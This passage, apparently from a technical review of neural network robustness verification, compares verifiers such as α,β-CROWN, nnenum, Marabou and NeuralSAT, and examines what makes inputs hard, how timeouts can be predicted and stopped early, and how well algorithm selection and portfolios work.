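Memory failures are closer to timeouts. On the MNIST networks with ReLU neurons, nnenum with a 3-gigabyte limit ran out of memory on 746 instances. With a 30-gigabyte limit, it solved only a few more, and most of the 746 timed out instead.

### Four kinds of proof

*Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* divides verifiers by what they construct to prove an input robust.

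| Kind of proof | What the verifier constructs | What drives the cost | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single relaxation | One positive lower bound for the whole region | The bounding passes | CROWN, α-CROWN |
| Partition | Smaller pieces that cover the region, each with a positive bound | The number of pieces | α,β-CROWN, one mode of Marabou |
| Refutation | A proof that no combination of neuron states allows a counterexample | The number of partial combinations tried | NeuralSAT, another mode of Marabou |
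| Reachable set | A set that contains every output the network can produce | The growth of the set's description from layer to layer | nnenum, NNV |

Many tools combine these methods. α,β-CROWN computes a relaxation for each piece of its partition, and nnenum both splits the region and computes reachable sets.

A single relaxation settles only inputs whose worst-case margin exceeds the relaxation gap. A partition suits inputs where a few splits raise the bounds greatly. A refutation search records each conflict it finds to avoid trying the same combination again, so it should suit inputs where a few small conflicts rule out many combinations. Reachable sets should suit networks that shrink changes to the input, because this keeps the sets small.

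The last two predictions are conjectures, and the results support only one of them. On the contractive networks, nnenum was the fastest of the five verifiers, as expected. However, PyRAT averaged 4 seconds and Marabou 8, so reachable sets were not essential.

The results on the mutually exclusive pairs contradict the prediction about refutation. The two neurons in a pair can never both be off. This fact takes one line to derive and should be ideal for a refutation search. Yet the two refutation tools, NeuralSAT and Marabou, did worst among the verifiers that supported these networks. This may be because the later layers, which take maxima and minima over the pairs, add more unstable neurons. PyRAT did best, but the classification does not cover it, so the kind of proof cannot explain its result.

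The two refutation tools came first on Oval21, but this is also weak evidence for the method because α,β-CROWN ran without its usual hardware.

König's results provide a cleaner comparison, because the networks and images stayed the same while ε took nine values from 0.004 to 0.04. On the MNIST networks, most of the other single-core tools solved far more instances than Marabou at small ε, but Marabou matched or beat them at large ε. Across all nine values, Marabou solved 784 instances that none of the other four tools did, the most of any tool. It may depend less on tight initial bounds, which are harder to compute for a large region. It may also have been better at finding counterexamples, which are more common at large ε.

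The comparison also depends on the hardware and its price. König repeated the analysis with the time limit for the GPU tools divided by 46.9, to about 77 seconds per instance, to match the cost of renting a CPU for an hour. The GPU tools were still the cheapest choice in many cases, but over the full range of ε on the MNIST networks with ReLU neurons, Marabou solved the most instances that no other tool did.

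### Changing the formulation or the solver

Two complete tools differ in many ways. In the late 2010s, Tjeng and colleagues isolated some of these differences by altering one part of their mixed-integer verifier and running it on the same MNIST network and images.

One test made each neuron's bounds symmetric by replacing the lower bound l and upper bound u with −M and M, where M is the larger of −l and u. For a neuron with bounds −0.1 and 1.9, the new bounds are −1.9 and 1.9. This raises the largest error of its triangle relaxation from 0.095 to 0.95, although the neuron has not changed.

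The average time rose from 3.52 to 4,598 seconds per image, about 1,300 times as long. Computing bounds took 4,465 seconds of this, probably because looser ranges in early layers left more neurons to bound by linear programming in later ones. Search time also rose, from 0.08 to 133 seconds, and the median number of nodes rose from 0 to 105. The solver reached its limit on 3% of the images, so the true increase in search time was larger.

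The choice of optimiser had a smaller effect. Verification took 3.52 seconds on average with Gurobi, 18.92 with Cbc and 35.78 with GLPK. These figures do not show how much of the slowdown came from the search, because the optimiser also solves the linear programs that produce the bounds. The GLPK average is also hard to interpret. If each of the 380 images that GLPK left unfinished had run for the usual 1,200 seconds, those images alone would have brought the average to about 46 seconds.

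A strong general verifier can also be slower than an exact optimiser on part of a problem. *FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) verifies networks against changes to a few pixels, each of which may take any allowed value. It uses Gurobi, an exact optimiser, to solve the subproblems it cannot split further. With α,β-CROWN in place of Gurobi, verification took ten times as long on average on the smallest network tested with three changed pixels. Only three pixels can vary in each of these subproblems, which may leave so few unstable neurons that an exact optimiser finishes quickly.

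### Repeated runs of one verifier

Even one tool with fixed settings may take different times on the same input. The first source of variation is the attack, which starts from random points. Tjeng and colleagues explain that a gradient attack succeeds only if it starts in the part of the region from which descent leads to a counterexample. If that part makes up a fraction q of the region, the chance that at least one of n random starts succeeds is

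1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each attack start independently has a 0.001 chance of finding a counterexample, 100 starts succeed about 10% of the time and 1,000 starts about 63%. Verification of the same non-robust input could therefore end at the attack stage on one run and continue to a long search on the next.

An attack's starting point matters mainly for inputs whose robustness radius is just below ε, and hardly matters for those whose radius is well below it. On four MNIST networks, Tjeng and colleagues grouped the non-robust images by radius and attacked each from one random point. The success rate fell sharply as the radius approached ε.

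Timing can also change a result. Deng and colleagues ran FocusBranch and another tool, CoVerD+top-t-GP, twice on a small digit classifier with up to five changed pixels. Each run covered 70 images with no known counterexample and used one graphics processor with parallel processing turned off. In one run, FocusBranch verified 15 images and CoVerD+top-t-GP verified 18. In the other, FocusBranch verified 18 and CoVerD+top-t-GP verified 12, so the ranking reversed. The result changed for at least three images with FocusBranch and at least six with CoVerD+top-t-GP.

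Deng and colleagues blame the planning step. Before the search, each tool times sample subproblems and uses the results to plan its splits. When several plans look almost equally fast, small timing differences determine which one the tool chooses, and that plan can need many more subproblems than another. After the researchers smoothed the measurements, FocusBranch chose the same plan every time in their tests. The random seeds were probably not the cause, because both tools use a fixed seed for each image.

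Most verifiers that handle small changes to every pixel have no such planning step, so these figures do not show how much their results vary. But a verifier that ends a stage after a fixed number of seconds could have a similar problem, because on a busy machine it would start the search with looser bounds. Small differences in speed alone should change few results, because few runs finish close to the time limit.

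Running times vary much more in other kinds of search. Around 2000, Carla Gomes and colleagues showed that solvers that make random choices can have heavy-tailed running times on a single problem, meaning that most runs are short but a few are extremely long. Restarting helps in such cases. For example, if 30% of runs finish within ten seconds and the rest take hours, restarting every ten seconds gives an answer after about 33 seconds on average. Reordering the constraints can also change the running time of integer-programming solvers.

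Both effects should also appear in verifiers built on such solvers. They probably matter less for branch and bound with a fixed splitting rule, which makes few random choices. Restarts cannot help with a robust input if every available search tree is large.

### Inputs that are hard for every verifier

If difficulty came only from the tools, one verifier's failures would do little to predict another's. König's results allow a direct check, using the two best single-core tools on the 2,500 MNIST instances with ReLU neurons at ε = 0.012. One tool, nnenum, computes reachable sets. The other, VeriNet, combines symbolic bounds with splitting and a gradient-based attack.

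VeriNet solved 1,799 instances and nnenum solved 1,754. The published totals imply that together they solved between 1,817 and 1,844 different instances, with between 1,709 and 1,736 in common. VeriNet therefore solved at least 97% of the instances that nnenum solved. It also failed on about nine in ten of the instances that nnenum left unsolved.

Counting only the 42 instances that all five single-core tools solved makes the overlap look much smaller, but that count mostly reflects the weakest tools. One of the five solved only 358 instances in total, and another could not read the input format of many networks.

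α,β-CROWN and MN-BaB, which both run on graphics processors, also largely agreed on these MNIST instances. The published counts imply that both solved 2,050, that α,β-CROWN alone of the two solved 197, and that MN-BaB alone solved 53. α,β-CROWN solved the most instances of the three graphics-processor tools, yet one of the other two also solved every instance that it did.

Verifiers agree less about which instances they can solve when the inputs are non-robust. On the CIFAR-10 networks, 946 of the 972 instances that the single-core tools solved had counterexamples. Of the instances there that Neurify or VeriNet solved, about 18% were solved by only one of the two. For nnenum and VeriNet on MNIST, where most solved instances were robust, the figure was 4% to 7%. The networks and one of the tools also differ between these comparisons, but the result is consistent with chance playing a larger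 part in finding a counterexample than in completing a proof.

König's counts combine 25 networks for each image set, so part of the agreement comes from networks that are easy or hard overall. The counts do not measure how closely two tools would agree when ranking images by difficulty for a single network.

In the stress-testing paper, at least three of the five verifiers failed on each of seven Oval21 instances, and in all seven the margin was sensitive to more than 1,000 input coordinates. On the 22 polynomial networks, NeuralSAT proved 11 instances, and α,β-CROWN proved the same 11 and five more. Both tools proved instances with powers of 18, 20 and 22, but neither proved any with powers of 17, 19 or 21. This may be because even powers are convex and odd powers are not.

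There were exceptions even here. NeuralSAT proved the network with a power of 22 in 45 seconds but timed out on the one with a power of 2, which α,β-CROWN proved in 8 seconds.

The ranking by distance from the boundary was more consistent between the two tools. In the near-boundary tests described earlier, both failed once the region came close enough to the boundary, although NeuralSAT failed at distances where α,β-CROWN still succeeded.

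## Predicting which inputs will time out

Verifiers often fail on the same inputs, so it may be possible to recognise those inputs without running each one to the time limit. Researchers have tried measuring the instance before the run and monitoring the verifier during it. Either approach could save a lot of time, because unfinished runs usually take up most of the total running time.

### Five measures taken before the run

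*Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* introduces a Difficulty Profile, five numbers computable without access to a verifier's internals. Most of them come from sampling points x₁, …, x_N in the allowed region, some uniformly and some biased towards its boundary, and computing the margin M and its gradient ∇M at each point.

- **Smallest sampled margin:** M̂ = min M(xᵢ). A small positive value suggests that a counterexample may be close, and a negative value means that sampling has found one.
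- **Relative interval gap:** G = (M̂ − L) / (|M̂| + η), where L is the interval lower bound on the margin and η is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.
- **Unstable fraction:** U = unstable neurons / all neurons with a non-linear activation, using interval bounds.
- **Local-region complexity:** A = log(number of different gradients among the samples). Before counting, the program divides each gradient by the steepest slope in the region and rounds every entry to a grid of width τ.
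- **Effective gradient dimension:** d = the average over the samples of ‖∇M‖₁² / (‖∇M‖₂² + η). The numerator is the square of the sum of the absolute entries, and the denominator is the sum of their squares. If the margin depends equally on r coordinates, d is about r.

Local-region complexity is a proxy for the number of linear functions needed to approximate the margin across the region, a number that is too hard to compute. The effective gradient dimension matters because a search may quickly isolate sensitivity concentrated in a few coordinates, but not sensitivity spread over hundreds.

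The earlier two-neuron network shows how the measures behave. The table is for the case where the samples cover the region evenly and include its lowest point, and it leaves out η.

| Input | M̂ | G | U | A | d | What ends the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 0) | 1.5 | 0.67 | 1 | 1.10 | 0.50 | Interval bounds |
| (−0.5, 0) | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.39 | 0.94 | Triangle bound |
| (0, 0) | 0.5 | 4 | 1 | 1.39 | 1.25 | Search |
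| (0.5, 0) | −0.5 | 4 | 1 | 1.39 | 1.38 | Attack |

The unstable fraction is the same for all four inputs. The relative gap G puts the three robust inputs in the right order, and it has a natural threshold at 1. When M̂ is positive, G is below 1 exactly when L is above zero, in which case interval bounds alone prove the input robust. But G is 4 for both of the last two inputs, and only the sign of M̂ distinguishes the one that needs a search from the one for which an attack immediately finds a counterexample.

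### Weaknesses of the measures

When an input has many coordinates, random samples can greatly overestimate the worst-case margin. Suppose a 784-pixel image has a clean margin of 10, and the margin is linear, equally sensitive to every pixel, and falls to 0.5 in the worst case. The lowest margin among 1,000 randomly chosen corners of the region would typically be about 8.9, because a random corner raises the margin through some pixels and lowers it through others. One step of a gradient attack would reach 0.5.

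Local-region complexity can also fail in high dimensions. If the gradient is spread evenly over 1,000 coordinates, each entry is at most 0.001 after the division. Unless the grid spacing is about that small, every entry rounds to zero, so A is zero however much the gradient changes from point to point.

The researchers tried many other measures and dropped most because they correlated weakly with running times or timeouts. For example, they rejected the number of parameters because it does not separate easy large networks from hard small ones. They replaced the average sampled margin with the smallest sampled margin, since a single region with a low margin can determine the result for the instance.

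### Using the profile to explain timeouts

The paper applies the profile to two competition benchmarks. On MNIST_fc, the last 16 of the 90 instances have a relative interval gap G of at least 200,000, several orders of magnitude above the others. The researchers suggest that very loose interval bounds are the main obstacle for these instances. This is plausible, but G also becomes large when the sampled margin is tiny. An interval bound of −200,000 with a margin of 1 gives about the same G as a bound of −200 with a margin of 0.001.

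The researchers point to sensitivity spread over many coordinates to explain why most of the verifiers failed on seven Oval21 instances, numbers 10 to 16. Each has an effective gradient dimension above 1,000, more than twice the highest value on MNIST_fc. But part of the difference between the benchmarks is due to image size. The effective gradient dimension cannot exceed the number of input coordinates, which is 784 for an MNIST image and 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image, so no MNIST instance could have reached 1,000.

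Each group also consists of consecutive entries in its benchmark, so its instances may share a network or a value of ε. If they do, the profile may reflect a hard network instead of hard inputs.

The same caution applies to the paper's overall comparison of timed-out and solved instances, which pools all the benchmarks. Every verifier solved all 50 instances on the contractive networks, so any measure that happens to be low on those networks will appear to predict success. The earlier finding that the unstable fraction matters little when the effective gradient dimension is small also comes from these pooled results. This may be because a few splits are enough when the margin depends on only a few coordinates. The researchers do not claim that the profile captures everything that predicts running time.

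### Watching the run

Kaulen and colleagues took the second approach. They started the verifier, checked its progress every ten seconds, and stopped it if a classifier predicted with high confidence that it would not finish within the 600-second limit. They tested this on α,β-CROWN, VeriNet and Oval, another branch-and-bound verifier that runs on graphics processors.

Some of the classifier's features stay fixed once the early stages are over:

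- the clean margin
- the lowest margin that the attack reached
- the bounds from the incomplete stages
- the number of unstable neurons
- for VeriNet, the share of output constraints that the first linear program settled

Other features change as the search proceeds, including the number of branches created and bounded, the fraction already proved, the current bounds on the whole problem, and the depth of the tree. For the two verifiers that process branches in batches on a graphics processor, the features also include the number of batches.

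The classifier is a random forest that combines the votes of 200 decision trees. Each checkpoint has its own forest, because a search tree with 10,000 branches means something different after ten seconds than after five minutes. The researchers trained each forest on runs with known outcomes. The method stopped a run only when the forest's confidence in a timeout exceeded 99%, which in practice required almost all 200 trees to agree.

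The method caught 84% of timeouts, averaged over the 27 combinations of verifier and test set. It wrongly stopped 5% of the solvable runs that lasted more than ten seconds. König reports 85% and 5% in a later version of the same study. Running time fell by an average of 64% with every combination weighted equally, and total running time fell by 77%, from about 1,072 hours to 242.

Across all combinations, early stopping lost 41 of 13,348 answers, or 0.3%. This is far below 5% because most solved runs finish before the first checkpoint, so the classifier cannot stop them. The table shows three good results and the three worst. Conv Small is a small convolutional network for MNIST digits.

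| Test set | Verifier | Timeouts | Timeouts caught | Solvable runs stopped | Full time | Time with stopping | Answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou | α,β-CROWN | 307 | 99% | 10% | 51.73 h | 2.47 h | 1 |
| ResNet 2B | α,β-CROWN | 84 | 98% | 0% | 15.16 h | 4.30 h | 0 |
| MNIST, 5 layers of 100 | α,β-CROWN | 92 | 95% | 0% | 31.44 h | 21.97 h | 0 |
| Marabou | VeriNet | 324 | 95% | 53% | 54.28 h | 6.36 h | 8 |
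| Conv Small | α,β-CROWN | 1 | 100% | 20% | 1.26 h | 1.00 h | 10 |
| Conv Small | Oval | 22 | 9% | 0% | 6.06 h | 6.08 h | 0 |

All three failures come from a lack of examples. On Marabou, VeriNet solved so few instances after the first ten seconds that the forest had few slow successes to learn from, and it stopped about half of them. On Conv Small, α,β-CROWN timed out only once, and the method lost ten answers to save about 15 minutes. With Oval on the same network, the forest's confidence was almost never high enough to stop a run, so it saved no time.

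### How much of the saving is real

A simple alternative is a shorter time limit. With a ten-second limit, α,β-CROWN would take at most 1.4 hours on Marabou and lose between 11 and 15 answers. The classifier took 2.47 hours and lost one. It kept at least ten more answers than the short limit would, but needed about an extra hour of computing. That is useful, but a much smaller improvement than the drop from 51.73 hours to 2.47.

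The reported savings also leave out the cost of collecting training data. The researchers recorded full runs and then simulated early stopping, using four fifths of each test set to train the forests and the remaining fifth to test them, in rotation. Training a forest takes less than a quarter of a second, but each training input needs a run that may last 600 seconds. If someone runs n of N inputs in full and saves a fraction s of the time on the rest, the overall saving is about

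s × (1 − n/N)

With s = 0.64, training on 400 of 500 inputs saves 13% overall, while training on 400 of 10,000 saves 61%. Early stopping therefore suits large test sets on a single network. The researchers trained a separate set of forests for every verifier and test set, so the results do not show whether a forest trained on one network would work on another.

Users can also trade answers for time by changing the confidence threshold. The table shows this for the 500 CIFAR-100 instances.

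| Confidence needed to stop | α,β-CROWN time | Answers lost | VeriNet time | Answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never stop | 24.73 h | 0 | 40.25 h | 0 |
| 99% | 4.91 h | 1 | 19.52 h | 0 |
| 90% | 2.07 h | 5 | 6.09 h | 11 |
| 50% | 1.02 h | 18 | 1.79 h | 46 |

At the 50% threshold, α,β-CROWN used 4% of the original time and still returned 95% of its answers. Across the test sets, the number of answers rose roughly linearly with the threshold, while running time rose exponentially.

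### Which signals mattered

Kaulen and colleagues measured the importance of each feature by calculating Shapley values, which divide the credit for each prediction among the features, and by repeating the experiments with one feature left out at a time.

The state of the search tree mattered most for all three verifiers. For α,β-CROWN, the best signals were the number of branches created, the number already bounded and the current lower bound on the whole problem. The early bounds and the attack's result helped mainly at the first few checkpoints. But the early features were the most important on the two fully connected MNIST networks, where α,β-CROWN also uses mixed-integer programming.

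The clean margin mattered little for α,β-CROWN. The researchers suggest that the lowest margin found by the attack gives the same information more precisely, because it is a tighter upper bound on the worst-case margin. VeriNet's results support this explanation, since its attack is weaker and the clean margin was an important feature for it.

The number of unstable neurons also mattered little for α,β-CROWN and VeriNet. This seems to conflict with the ReluSplitter experiment, in which adding unstable neurons slowed verifiers down. Kaulen and colleagues point out that the count limits the depth of the tree, but 600 seconds is too short to explore a complete tree, so the limit has no effect. That explains why the count is a poor guide to the size of the full tree, but not why it adds so little as a measure of how loose the bounds are.

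The other features probably already contain this information. Unstable neurons make verification harder by loosening the bounds and adding possible splits, and the classifier's inputs include direct measurements of both the bounds and the growing tree. Information about unstable neurons may therefore add nothing to the prediction, even if they strongly affect running time.

The comparison also leaves out the easiest inputs, because the classifier makes predictions only for runs still going after ten seconds. Runs on many inputs with few unstable neurons may have finished by then. Among the remaining inputs to one network at one ε, the number of unstable neurons may not vary much. The feature analysis and the ReluSplitter results are therefore compatible.

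### Why exact running times are harder to predict

The same researchers also tried to predict how long each run would take, using a random forest and the features available after ten seconds. They measured the results with R², which is

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared differences from the mean)

The table shows R² for α,β-CROWN on six of the test sets. A perfect prediction scores 1, predicting the mean for every run scores 0, and anything worse is negative. The rank correlation measures only whether the predictions put the runs in the right order.

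| Test set | R² | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5 layers of 100 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| Conv Small | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| Marabou | −0.13 | 0.59 |
| Conv Big | −8.10 | −0.37 |

The best result was on a network where many running times fell between ten seconds and the limit. On Conv Big, a larger convolutional MNIST network, α,β-CROWN solved only one instance after the first ten seconds, so nearly all the remaining runs were recorded at the 600-second limit. With so little variation, even moderate errors give a very negative R². But Conv Big also had the largest prediction errors of any test set.

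Even the good scores may overstate how well the method predicts running times. The evaluation included timeouts, all recorded at the time limit, so a model could get much of its R² by separating timeouts from finished runs, even if it couldn't distinguish a 50-second run from a 200-second one.

Kaulen and colleagues concluded that the predictions did not generalise well enough to be useful, and König writes that precise prediction of running times for new instances seems impossible. This is unsurprising given how search trees grow. In the earlier model, where every split improves the bound equally, a search that needs 22 levels of splits takes four times as long as one that needs 20, so a small error in estimating the depth becomes a large error in time. Timeouts are easier to predict because searches that need 30 or 40 levels both run far past the limit, and mistaking one for the other doesn't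 change the prediction.

### Choosing or combining verifiers

If an input is likely to time out in one verifier, another might still solve it. A selector would predict the best verifier for each input and run only that one. *Per-instance Algorithm Selection for MIP-based Neural Network Verification* (Kareem, 2023) tested this idea on four configurations of the optimiser Gurobi. The test used all 10,000 MNIST test images on a network with one hidden layer of 500 neurons, with ε = 0.1 and a time limit of 9,600 seconds.

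Choosing a configuration for each image seemed to offer a large gain, since no configuration was the fastest on more than about a third of the images. Kareem extracted hundreds of features from each mixed-integer problem, including statistics from solving its first node, and gave them to AutoFolio, a program that builds and tunes selectors automatically. The selector could not pick the best configuration because the features did not predict running time well enough. There were four configurations, so an even split would make each one fastest on a quarter of the images. Some of the differences between them may therefore have been due to chance, which no feature could predict.

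The features predicted the verifier's answer much better than its running time. With timeouts excluded, a random forest was 98% accurate at predicting whether an instance had a counterexample. Always guessing "robust" would have been about 89% accurate, since that share of the finished instances on this network were robust. The 98% figure doesn't cover the timeouts, which are the only inputs where a prediction would add information, and even an accurate prediction there would not be a proof.

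A portfolio runs several verifiers on the same input at once and stops when any of them finds an answer, so there is no need to choose one in advance. *Auto-Verify* (Spek, 2023) describes earlier work in which portfolios of mixed-integer solver configurations cut processor time by factors of 1.6 to 10.3. Spek then combined whole verifiers, choosing from α,β-CROWN, Oval, nnenum and VeriNet. The portfolio had one full machine, as did each verifier when run alone, so the verifiers in the portfolio had to share processors.

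The table compares α,β-CROWN, the best single tool, with two portfolios of verifiers, one with default settings and one with automatically tuned settings. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 sets use ε = 0.012 and a limit of five minutes per instance. The TLL set uses networks with a lattice structure and a limit of ten minutes. Instances that ended in errors count as unsolved.

| Test set | Instances | α,β-CROWN | Default portfolio | Tuned portfolio |
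|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2,500 | 15.3 h, 99 unsolved | 10.3 h, 92 unsolved | 11.1 h, 104 unsolved |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,300 | 46.7 h, 482 unsolved | 42.5 h, 430 unsolved | 73.9 h, 808 unsolved |
| TLL | 32 | 1.73 h, 10 unsolved | 1.72 h, 10 unsolved | 1.71 h, 10 unsolved |

The default portfolio was 1.5 times as fast as α,β-CROWN on MNIST, but it solved only seven more instances. Those seven account for at most about 2,100 of the 18,281 seconds saved. The rest averages roughly seven seconds per instance, about the same as the difference between the two median times, 9.4 and 2.5 seconds. Most of the gain therefore came from easy inputs, which nnenum usually finished first. This fits the earlier evidence that an input too hard for one good verifier is usually too hard for the others.

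Tuning made the portfolios worse on both image sets, although Spek's program had 24 hours to build each one. Spek attributes this to long running times, large differences between instances, and verifiers that often crash. On CIFAR-10, the tuned portfolio returned errors on 24.5% of instances, compared with 13% for the default one.

### How early stopping affects robustness figures

Stopping a run early can return "unknown" for an input that the verifier would have decided with more time, which widens the gap between the lower and upper bounds on robust accuracy. On Conv Small, α,β-CROWN left 1 of the 980 images (0.1%) undecided when it ran to the time limit and 11 (1.1%) with early stopping.

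The lost answers all come from runs that needed more than ten seconds, so they are not a random sample. The certified set therefore contains fewer inputs that lie close to a decision boundary or have loose bounds. On Marabou, VeriNet lost less than 5% of its answers but about half of its slow ones, so the remaining results lack much of the evidence about what makes a solvable input slow.

Leaving unknowns out of the statistics hides this effect. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* reports robustness only for queries that finished. In one set of further tests, an average of 8.6% did not. If a fraction q is unfinished and a share r of the rest is robust, the true share lies between

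(1 − q)r  and  (1 − q)r + q

With r at 90% and q at 5%, the true share could be anywhere from 85.5% to 90.5%. Early stopping raises q. Because each network has its own classifier, the increase can differ between networks, which can distort comparisons between them.

Early stopping makes sense only for people who pay for computing time. The competition gives no bonus for speed, as Ladner and colleagues note, so a tool that stops early can only lose points. Someone verifying thousands of images can check what early stopping misses by letting a random sample of the runs the classifier would stop continue to the time limit. The share that finish gives an estimate of how many answers are lost, and their results show whether the lost inputs are mostly robust or non-robust.
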